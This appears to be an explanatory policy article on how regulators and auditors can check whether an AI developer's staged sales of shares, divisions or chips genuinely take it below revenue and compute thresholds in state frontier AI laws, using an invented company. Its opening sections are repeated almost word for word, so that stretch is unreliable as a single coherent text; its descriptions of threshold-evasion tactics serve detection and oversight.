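# How regulators and auditors can verify that an AI developer's staged reductions in ownership, control or compute are genuine

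## What a staged reduction is and which AI rules it can take a developer out of

A staged reduction is a series of steps by which an AI developer, or an investor in one, lowers its ownership, control or computing power over time. Companies give up shares, divisions and hardware for many commercial reasons, but these reductions particularly interest regulators because several AI laws apply in full only to developers above a certain size. A developer that shrinks may drop out of those laws, and one that only appears to shrink may persuade people that it is no longer covered.

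Harrow is an invented company that has trained one large model, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its main business earns $400 million a year and its medical-software division another $180 million. Calder, a cloud company with revenue of $3 billion, owns 70% of Harrow's shares. In January 2027 Calder sells most of its stake to a group of funds and keeps 30%. At the end of September 2027 Harrow spins off the medical division and gives the division's shares to Harrow's shareholders. In June 2028 Harrow transfers its chips to a partner, Tarn, and rents time on them. In July 2028, 18 months after Calder's sale, Harrow's lawyers write to the California Attorney General to say that the state's frontier AI law no longer covers the company.

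The lawyers are wrong in July 2028. Six months later they may be right about the heaviest duties in the law, but not about the rest, and the chips are not the reason. Explaining this requires a few definitions and then the exact wording of the statutes.

### Ownership, control, affiliates and compute

Ownership means holding shares in a company, which carry a claim on its profits. Control is the power to decide what the company does. The two usually go together, but an investor with 30% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board has control, and one with 60% in non-voting shares may have none. UK merger law also distinguishes the ability to influence a company's policy from the ability to determine it. A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it.

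California, New York and Illinois all define "affiliate" this way, but none of their lists of definitions explains "control" or sets a percentage at which it begins. Harrow's position therefore depends on whether Calder's 30% counts as control. If the funds are scattered and passive, Calder may still choose the directors with that stake, and then it remains an affiliate. The spin-off has the same weakness because the new shares went to Harrow's shareholders, which gave Calder 30% of the medical company too. If 30% is enough to control both companies, all three are affiliates of one another.

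Compute can mean chips or the number of operations they perform, which engineers count in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point). Selling chips does not reduce the number of operations a developer has already performed. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that threshold, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

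A line of this kind is a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of its examples from older law is the $250 billion in assets above which the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely. For a staged reduction, the most important property of the quantity is whether it can go down.

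### The status of having trained a model

Three American states have frontier AI laws with nearly the same structure. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws put some duties on every "frontier developer" and heavier ones on a "large frontier developer".

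California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training one model in stages. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that developers might split a large project into sub-projects, each below a reporting threshold. California's rule prevents this when the sub-projects all train the same model, but not when they train separate ones. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would both be below the threshold.

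The definition's verb is in the past tense, and it has no clause under which the status lapses. Harrow has trained a frontier model, so it would keep the status even if it sold shares, chips or divisions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses the same words.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the present tense, defining a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company that has given up its chips and stopped training could argue that it no longer trains anything and so falls outside the law. The argument has some basis, because Illinois modelled its law on the other two, and a court may assume that legislators who copy a text and change the tense intend a different meaning.

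Still, the rest of the Illinois Act fits badly with that reading. Section 18 forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current filing. Most deployment comes after training, so if the status ended with the training run, the words "deploy" and "operate" would cover almost nothing. "Trains" is probably better read as describing a kind of company, much as "a person who builds houses" covers a builder between jobs. No court or agency has ruled on the question, and none could have, because the Act has not yet taken effect.

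So the status of frontier developer is close to permanent in California and New York, and probably in Illinois, but the duties attached to it are less durable. Harrow must report safety incidents that involve "its" frontier models and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new one. If it sold its only frontier model and never trained another, it would still be a frontier developer but would have almost no duties.

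A company that buys the finished model and offers it to the public has not trained it, so on a literal reading the company is not a frontier developer. The rule on affiliates does not change this, because it applies only to the revenue test. New York and Illinois partly address the problem by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator could treat a seller and a friendly buyer as one developer. California's list of definitions has no such entry.

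### The revenue test

In all three states, a large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This is the test that a developer can stop meeting, because it applies anew each January regardless of whether the company met it before.

In July 2028, the relevant year for Harrow is 2027. Its main business earned $400 million that year, and the medical division, which Harrow owned for nine months of it, brought in about $135 million. Harrow's own revenue was therefore about $535 million, so the company is large throughout 2028 even if Calder's revenue is excluded. On 1 January 2029 the relevant year becomes 2028, when Harrow earned $400 million. From that day Harrow falls outside the test, provided that neither Calder nor the medical company is an affiliate. Including the medical company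 would raise the total to $580 million, and adding Calder would bring it to nearly $3.6 billion.

The delay of up to a year also works in a developer's favour. A company that earned $480 million in 2028 is not large in 2029, whatever it earns in 2029. A fast-growing business can therefore avoid the heavier duties for a full year if its earnings the year before were low enough, or were arranged to look that way.

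The wording also leaves open which date determines who counts as an affiliate. Suppose Calder had sold every share in December 2027 and Harrow had earned only $400 million that year. If "its affiliates" means the affiliates at the time Harrow's status is assessed, Harrow stops being large on 1 January 2028. If it means the affiliates during the year the revenue comes from, Harrow stays large until 2029. No regulator has chosen between the two readings. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, considering, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's regulator can make rules directly. An auditor therefore needs the text in force on the date in question.

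New York's original Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A company could never have left this category, because total past spending doesn't fall. The March 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's yearly revenue test to bring the two laws into line, which also made it possible for a company to leave the category.

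In California, a developer that is no longer covered by the rules does not have to write and follow a published framework for managing catastrophic risk, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. In Illinois, it also avoids the yearly independent audit, which, like the state's framework duty, begins on 1 January 2028. In New York and Illinois, it no longer has to file a statement of who owns it.

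A developer that falls below $500 million may also escape most of the penalties. The main penalty clause in Illinois, section 25, covers a *large* frontier developer that hides a safety incident or fails to publish a required document. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. Gluck summarises California's penalty clause in the same terms. I think this is the most underrated feature of the two laws, because it can leave compliance with the remaining duties largely up to the developer, unless some other law supplies a remedy.

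## What a staged reduction is and which AI rules it can take a developer out of

A staged reduction is a series of steps by which an AI developer, or an investor in one, reduces its ownership, control or computing power. Companies sell shares, shed divisions and transfer hardware for many commercial reasons. Regulators pay particular attention to these reductions because several AI laws apply in full only to developers above a certain size. A developer may shrink enough that those laws no longer fully apply to it, or may persuade people that they don't by only appearing to shrink.

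Harrow is an invented company that has trained one large model, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its main business earns $400 million a year and its medical-software division another $180 million. Calder, a cloud company with revenue of $3 billion, owns 70% of Harrow's shares. In January 2027 Calder sells most of its stake to a group of funds and keeps 30%. At the end of September 2027 Harrow spins off the medical division and gives the new company's shares to Harrow's existing shareholders. In June 2028 Harrow transfers its chips to a partner, Tarn, and rents time on them. In July 2028, 18 months after Calder's sale, Harrow's lawyers write to the California Attorney General that the state's frontier AI law no longer covers the company.

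The lawyers are wrong in July 2028. Six months later they may be right about the law's heaviest duties, for reasons unrelated to the chips, but they are still wrong about the rest. The explanation depends on a few definitions and the exact wording of the statutes.

### Ownership, control, affiliates and compute

Ownership means holding shares in a company, which carry a claim on its profits. Control is the power to decide what the company does. The two usually go together, but they don't have to. An investor with 30% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board has control, while an investor with 60% in non-voting shares may have none. UK merger law also distinguishes the ability to influence a company's policy from the ability to determine it. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same party controls both.

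California, New York and Illinois all define "affiliate" in that way, but none of their lists of definitions explains "control" or sets a percentage at which it begins. This leaves Harrow's status uncertain. If the funds are scattered and passive, Calder may still choose Harrow's directors with its 30%, and the two companies would then remain affiliates. The spin-off has the same problem because the new shares went to Harrow's own shareholders, so Calder also holds 30% of the medical company. If 30% is enough for control of both companies, all three are affiliates of one another.

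Compute can mean the chips themselves or the number of operations they perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step). Selling chips does not reduce the number of operations a developer has already performed. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

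A line of this kind is a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as a simple decision rule for giving more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. Its examples from older law include the $250 billion in assets above which the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely. For a staged reduction, the most important property of the quantity is whether it can go down.

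### The status of having trained a model

Three American states have frontier AI laws with nearly the same structure. Each puts some duties on every "frontier developer" and heavier ones on a "large frontier developer". California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

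California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training one model in stages. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that developers might split a large project into sub-projects, each below a reporting threshold. California's rule prevents the simplest version of this, but a developer could still train two separate models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and stay below the threshold.

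The definition covers a developer that has trained a frontier model. Harrow has done so, and it would still be covered after selling shares, chips or divisions because the definition has no clause under which that status lapses. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same wording.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs by using the present tense, defining a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company that has given up its chips and stopped training could argue that it no longer meets this definition. The argument has some merit because Illinois modelled its law on the other two but changed the tense, and a court may assume that the legislators intended the change to have an effect.

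Still, the rest of the Illinois Act fits badly with that reading. Section 18 forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current filing. Most deployment comes after training, so if the status ended with the training run, the words "deploy" and "operate" would apply to almost nothing. "Trains" is probably better read as describing a kind of company, much as "a person who builds houses" covers a builder between jobs. No court or agency has ruled on the point.

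So the status of frontier developer is close to permanent in California and New York, and probably in Illinois, but the duties that come with it are less durable. Harrow must report safety incidents involving "its" frontier models and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new one. If it sold its only frontier model and never trained another, it would still be a frontier developer but would have almost no duties.

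A company that acquires the finished model and offers it to the public has not trained it, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer. The rule on affiliates does not change this, because affiliates count only toward the revenue test. New York and Illinois partly address the gap by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator there could try to treat a seller and a friendly buyer as one developer. California's definitions include no such provision.

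### The revenue test

In all three states, a large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This is the test that a developer can stop meeting, because it applies anew each January regardless of the company's status in earlier years.

In July 2028, the test uses Harrow's 2027 revenue. The main business earned $400 million that year, and the medical division brought in about $135 million during the nine months Harrow owned it. Harrow's own revenue was about $535 million, so it counts as large throughout 2028 even if Calder's revenue is excluded. On 1 January 2029 the relevant year becomes 2028, when Harrow earned $400 million. Harrow then falls outside the test, provided that neither Calder nor the medical company is an affiliate. Including the medical company would raise the total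 to $580 million, and including Calder would raise it to nearly $3.6 billion.

The time lag can also work in a developer's favour. A company that earned $480 million in 2028 does not count as large in 2029, however much it earns that year. A fast-growing business can therefore avoid the heavier duties for a full year if its revenue was low enough the year before.

The wording also doesn't specify when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. Suppose Calder had sold every share in December 2027 and Harrow had earned only $400 million that year. If "its affiliates" means the affiliates at the time of asking, Harrow stops being large on 1 January 2028. If it means the affiliates during the year the revenue was earned, Harrow remains large until 2029. No regulator has yet chosen between the two readings, and the definitions may change. California's Department of Technology must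 recommend updates to them by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, taking into account, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify whom the law covers. New York's regulator can make rules directly, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. An auditor therefore needs the text in force on the date in question.

New York nearly had a test that no one could leave. Its original Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Total past spending never falls. The 2026 amendment put California's yearly revenue test in its place, which aligned the two laws and, as a side effect, gave large developers a way out. (New York also has an exit of its own: Gluck notes that the Act reaches only models that someone develops,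 deploys or operates at least partly in the state.)

In California, a developer that leaves the large category no longer has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. In Illinois it also avoids the yearly independent audit, which, like the framework duty there, begins on 1 January 2028. In New York and Illinois it no longer has to file a statement of who owns it.

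A developer that falls below $500 million in revenue may also escape most of the penalties. The main penalty clause in Illinois, section 25, covers a *large* frontier developer that fails to report a safety incident or to publish a required document. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. Gluck summarises California's penalty clause in similar terms. Falling below the threshold can therefore make the remaining duties nearly unenforceable, unless another law supplies a remedy. Developers with modest revenue of their own and a high-revenue parent have the most to gain, because a single sale of control can bring them below the threshold.

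### Europe and the federal government

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and applies to the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The presumption does not depend on the developer's revenue or shareholders. Harrow's model was trained with thirty times the threshold amount of compute, so it will remain above the threshold. A developer can ordinarily rebut a legal presumption with evidence, so Harrow might try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, but selling shares would not support that argument.

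The United States has no federal statute of this kind as of December 2026. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations, but it is no longer in force. The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is voluntary. It invites companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Officials decide which models qualify using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, so a developer cannot leave the order's scope by getting smaller, but it can decline to take part.

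The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would set a federal threshold by covering developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and one of its sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Export controls have already had to address the difference between owning chips and using them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule of 16 November aimed at Chinese developers who rented time on restricted chips in overseas data centres, an arrangement similar to Harrow's with Tarn.

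There is disagreement about whether rules should attach to models or to companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours companies, arguing that a fixed model threshold soon covers older technology and, with it, small firms that cannot afford to comply. This is a fair objection to model thresholds, but a company, unlike a finished training run, can divide itself, sell parts and change owners. Any regulator that attaches duties to companies must therefore check their reorganisations.

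### Is each reduction real, and do the steps form one plan?

Checking a reorganisation involves two easily confused questions. One is whether each reduction is real, meaning that the seller no longer has the power or economic interest it claims to have given up. The other is whether the steps form a single plan, arranged from the start to reach one result. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other, as four versions of Harrow's story show.

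| | The steps form one plan | The steps are separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Every reduction is real** | In January 2027 Harrow and Calder agree on a paper that lists all the steps and the goal of falling below $500 million. Independent buyers pay full price, and Calder gives up any say over both companies. | Calder sells because it needs cash, and gives up its say. Months later Harrow's board decides that the medical business will do better alone. In 2028 Tarn offers to run the chips more cheaply. |
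| **At least one reduction is a sham** | The same paper has a secret annex. The funds will vote as Calder directs, and the medical company will pass its income back to Harrow. | Calder, to tidy its own accounts, lends the funds the purchase price and goes on directing their votes. Harrow's managers know nothing of this and later spin off the medical division for their own reasons. |

In both sham cases, the regulator does not need to prove a plan. Calder still controls Harrow, so Calder's $3 billion in revenue counts and Harrow never left the large category. This is true even if Harrow's managers acted in good faith, because the revenue test does not depend on intent. Evidence of a plan may still help explain why the sham exists or how serious it is.

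Real reductions without a plan give a regulator nothing to object to. Harrow leaves the large category when the calendar turns.

Real reductions made under a single plan are hard to judge. If Harrow's lawyers wrote to the Attorney General again in January 2029, every figure in the new letter could be true, and the board paper would still show what the figures were for. A company can plan a sale and then really make it, so the paper would not prove that the sales were fake, and an auditor who confirmed that each sale was real could not conclude that there was no plan. The plan can, however, reveal an outcome that no single step shows. If the paper also provides for Harrow to buy the medical company back in 2030, then Harrow intended the reduction to be temporary.

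### When staying below a threshold is lawful

A company may lawfully arrange its affairs to fall below a threshold. Lawmakers set thresholds to exempt some companies. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test to SB 53, initially set at $100 million, its stated aim was to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. A developer that really has become small belongs to the group the legislature chose to exempt, whatever its motive for shrinking. Revenue is not a measure of danger, and Harrow's model is exactly as capable after the spin-off as before, but these are objections to where the legislature drew the line.

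A staged reduction is most clearly unlawful when the facts are not as the developer presents them. If Calder still controls Harrow, each framework Harrow failed to publish and each audit it skipped is a violation, and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. False information in the Illinois ownership filing carries a further penalty of $1,000 a day until the developer corrects it. Even a real reduction does not excuse anything the developer failed to do while it was still large. In New York and Illinois, the law may also count companies as one person if they act in concert, even if they are separate on paper.

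Beyond that, the law is uncertain. Tax law and merger control have rules that let an authority treat separate steps as one transaction. The Illinois Act has no such rule, so a regulator there who faced real sales made under a single plan would have to argue from the Act's general purpose. That argument would be harder to make in California, because the legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A court could reasonably conclude that the lawmakers saw the gap and meant to close it themselves.

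## Recording who held what before the first step, and what developers must disclose

When Harrow's lawyers write to the Attorney General in July 2028, they could attach an accurate share register, list of assets and set of contracts, all dated 1 January 2028. These would show Calder as an investor with 30% and the medical company as a separate business. An auditor who saw only these documents would not learn that Calder had held 70% of Harrow a year earlier, or that Harrow had owned the medical business until September 2027. The same records dated 31 December 2026 would show both holdings.

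Verification starts from a baseline, a dated record of who held what before the first step. The regulator should choose the baseline date, because the developer benefits from a late one. The date should be before the earliest transaction that could belong to the series, even if the developer considers that transaction unrelated.

Records of holdings made before a reduction are much more useful than a later reconstruction. In June 2026 Amazon did not disclose what percentage it owned of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders estimated a stake in the mid-to-high teens from Amazon's public filings, and that they knew Google held about 14% only because court documents had confirmed it. If Amazon had announced that month that it had cut its stake to 12%, outsiders could not have told whether it had given up a fifth of its holding or a third.

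### What goes into the baseline

| Part of the baseline | What to record | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, votes and convertible rights | The number of shares each holder has in each class, the votes they carry, and any notes or options that can become shares | Share register, company charter, note agreements, the holders' own accounts |
| Board and veto rights | Who can appoint or remove each director, which decisions need an investor's consent, who may attend board meetings as an observer | Charter, shareholder agreements, board minutes |
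| Chips | Chips owned, leased and reserved, listed separately, with location, end date and minimum payment | Invoices, leases, data-centre records, suppliers' contracts |
| Models | Each set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), who has copies, which earlier models it came from, and every licence | Training and access logs, licence agreements |
| Loans and guarantees | Who lent to whom, who pays if the borrower cannot, and what the lender may then seize or veto | Loan agreements, bank records |

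A description of a shareholding needs to include any conversion rights and caps as well as the percentage held. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Before selling shares to the public, an American company files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's S-1 put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%. Yet NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake.

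If an investor with a cap of 12% owns 14.7%, one possible explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. Amazon has 1.92 billion shares in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or roughly 13 billion shares. It put the fully diluted value, which includes every share that notes, options and similar rights could create, at about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 18 billion shares. Amazon's holding is about 14.5% of the smaller total and under 11% of the larger one, so a report that switched from the smaller to the larger would show a fall of almost four percentage points even if nobody had sold any shares. The baseline should give the number of shares and the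 total behind each percentage.

The record should also include rights that change when shares are sold. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but they become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). If an auditor recorded only that the shares had no votes, such a sale would look like the exit of an investor that never had a say, when it would actually create votes, and it would matter who held them.

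The record should include contracts because they can remain in force after an investor sells its shares. According to NDTV Profit, Amazon has no board seat or observer at Anthropic, but Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, so the commitment would stand even if Amazon sold all its shares in Anthropic.

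A developer may lease or reserve far more chips than it owns. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. An auditor can't list these deals individually from public records. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, says the two largest, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' own filings only as part of much bigger totals. An auditor therefore needs the contracts from both the developer and its suppliers. Harrow's transfer to Tarn shows why the table lists owned and reserved chips separately. Harrow could give up every chip it owned and keep the first right to use the same machines.

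### Section 1428, clause by clause

From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to file a statement of who owns them, under section 1428 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). California's SB 53 does not require one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

Under Subdivision 1, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services.

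Subdivision 2 lets the office prescribe the form and its contents. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. The section does not define "material" or set a number of days for the renewal. An exclusive licence can give another company nearly everything of value in a model without transferring ownership, so it may not trigger a renewal.

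Subdivision 3 lists the contents. The developer gives its business names, its addresses, three contacts and its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who did so at any time in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only those with 50% or more, and no former owners. (The clause also refers to "such owner" without having introduced one. It presumably means the developer.)

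A private developer with a listed parent meets both conditions. The cautious reading is that it files both lists, but a developer might argue that the 50% list replaces the longer 5% list. Suppose Calder, which holds 30% of Harrow after January 2027, is a listed company. On that argument, Harrow would name no owner. But the argument only works if Calder is Harrow's parent, in which case Calder's revenue keeps Harrow in the large category. If Harrow says instead that 30% gives Calder no control, Harrow has no listed parent and must file the 5% list with Calder's name on it. The office should make Harrow state in writing whether Calder is its parent.

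Under subdivision 4 the large developers share the office's running costs pro rata, though the section doesn't specify the basis for the shares. When one developer leaves, the others pay more, which gives them a small reason to question its departure. Under subdivision 6 the office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, so competitors can at least see who has left.

Subdivision 5 sets the penalty for failing to file or to correct false information at $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid costs. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of $500 million. The Attorney General may be able to ask for more under section 1427 of the same Act, which allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires. An ownership statement seems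 to fit that description. Subdivision 5 also has a drafting slip, because it penalises people who operate a "large frontier model" without a statement, and the Act never defines that term.

### What the statement would reveal

The five-year list of former owners is the most useful part of the section. An investor that cut its stake from 30% to 4% in March 2027 would remain on the list until March 2032, as long as the developer kept filing. A private developer's first statement, in January 2027, must cover the period since January 2022, so an investor could not avoid being listed by selling just before the Act took effect.

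But the section requires only a list of people. It does not mention the size of each stake or the date it changed. Suppose Harrow files the 5% list on 1 January 2027, naming Calder. Later that month Calder sells 40% of the company to ten funds, which take 4% each. Calder is still above 5% and none of the funds is, so the list stays the same unless the funds are acting in concert and count as one person. Harrow can argue that it need not renew because nothing it reported has changed. The spin-off and the transfer of chips do not change the list either. The two-year renewal then falls due on 1 January 2029, the day Harrow says it has left the large category and no longer has to file, so the office would have one accurate statement from before the first step and nothing after it.

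The office can fix much of this without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power under the amended Act as broad. If the office's form required the size of each stake, Calder's drop from 70% to 30% would clearly be a material change. The form could also ask for the dates of changes and for convertible rights.

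A better form would not change who has to file. The duty would still end when a developer's revenue dropped below the threshold, and it would not cover a model's buyer if that buyer had trained no frontier model of its own. When a developer sells a model, the office may therefore never receive a filing from the buyer, even if the seller files.

A listed developer's statement may name nobody. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and will be a large frontier developer in 2027. As a private company it would have had to name Amazon and Google in its first statement. Because it listed six weeks before the Act takes effect, the 50% rule applies, and neither of them comes close. (There is no sign that section 1428 influenced the timing of a share sale that raised more than $107 billion.)

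The Act does not define "interest", so it is unclear whether anyone holds "a fifty percent or greater interest" in Anthropic. The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has one share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither share has any financial value. If an interest is a claim on profits, Anthropic would have no one to list. If it is voting power, Anthropic would list Founder LLC, and if it is power over the board, it would list the trust too. Voting power is probably the better reading, since an empty list would serve no purpose, but the office should settle the point in its rules before the first statements arrive.

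For a listed developer, securities filings supply much of the information that New York does not collect. Anthropic's S-1 is a far better baseline than any section 1428 statement would be. But as Asianet Newsable notes, it does not name investors who held less than 5% and were not selling. One of them, ICONIQ Capital, reportedly owned a stake worth about $17 billion.

### Disclosure by shareholders and buyers

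Federal securities law also puts duties on the shareholder. In its long-standing form, Schedule 13D is a report that an investor files with the SEC after acquiring more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a listed company. The investor states why it bought them, whether it plans to buy or sell more, change the board or break up the company, and what agreements it has with others about the shares. Investors who act together count as a group and add up their holdings, and passive investors can use a shorter form. (The SEC revises these rules from time to time, so an auditor should check the thresholds and deadlines in force.)

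If Harrow were listed and Calder had to file a Schedule 13D, the filing would have to include any plan to sell in stages, whereas Section 1428 does not require anyone to disclose plans. But Schedule 13D does not cover private companies such as Harrow, and because it concerns voting shares, it probably does not cover Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic either.

The other federal model is the premerger filing required by the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. The parties to certain acquisitions must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and cannot complete the deal until a waiting period ends. They supply financial data and documents about the deal's structure and strategic reasons, and an officer or director certifies that the form is complete and accurate, according to Davis Polk's *Parties Sue FTC Seeking To Enjoin Implementation Of New HSR Rules* (2025).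 Fines for false or missing information exceed $50,000 a day, fifty times New York's rate.

In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer HSR form that also required a written explanation of the deal's purpose and details of officers, directors and some minority investors, according to Steptoe's *Update On New HSR Rule* (2025). A federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026) reports that companies have been able to use the older form again since 19 March 2026, and that the longer one is now voluntary. The older rules apply while the FTC appeals, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2026).

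An auditor would learn only a little about Harrow from premerger filings. Ten funds that each bought 4% might not have to file, and a spin-off to existing shareholders has no outside buyer. The transfer of chips to Tarn is the step most likely to require a filing. But if a filing exists, its documents on the strategic reasons for the deal are good evidence, because the companies produced them before anyone questioned the exit. The federal agencies keep these filings confidential, so a state regulator would have to ask the companies for copies.

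### An exit filing

None of these rules makes a developer explain why it has stopped being covered. An exit filing would do so. It should fall due some time before the developer stops complying, say 60 days, because a duty that began on the first day outside the category would bind nobody. Harrow would file by 2 November 2028 with an estimate of its revenue for the year, and confirm the figure in January. New York's office could probably require this by rule, since Morrison Foerster read its powers as extending to additional reporting requirements. The filing would contain:

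- the baseline and the current position, in the same units and with the same denominators;
- every stage of the reduction, completed or planned, with its date, who approved it and what it depends on (for Harrow, any plan to buy the medical company back in 2030);
- every option, convertible note or right of first refusal that could restore what the seller gave up;
- every side agreement about votes, income, staff, chips or model weights, including unwritten understandings, or a statement that there are none;
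- the source of the buyers' money, including any loan or guarantee from the seller;
- a certification that all of this is complete and true, with an officer's signature.

Much of the exit filing's value comes from the statement that there are no side agreements. Section 1428 does not require Harrow to mention a secret annex, so it can keep quiet about one without lying. In an exit filing it would have to disclose the annex or sign a false statement, and a false statement is much easier to prove than a motive.

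Calder and the funds, as well as Harrow, should sign statements about their own arrangements. If Calder lent the funds the money to buy their shares and kept directing their votes without telling Harrow's managers, Harrow's chief executive could certify an incorrect filing in good faith. The office has no obvious power over a shareholder that isn't itself a developer, but it can require Harrow to attach the shareholders' statements and name any shareholder that refused to give one.

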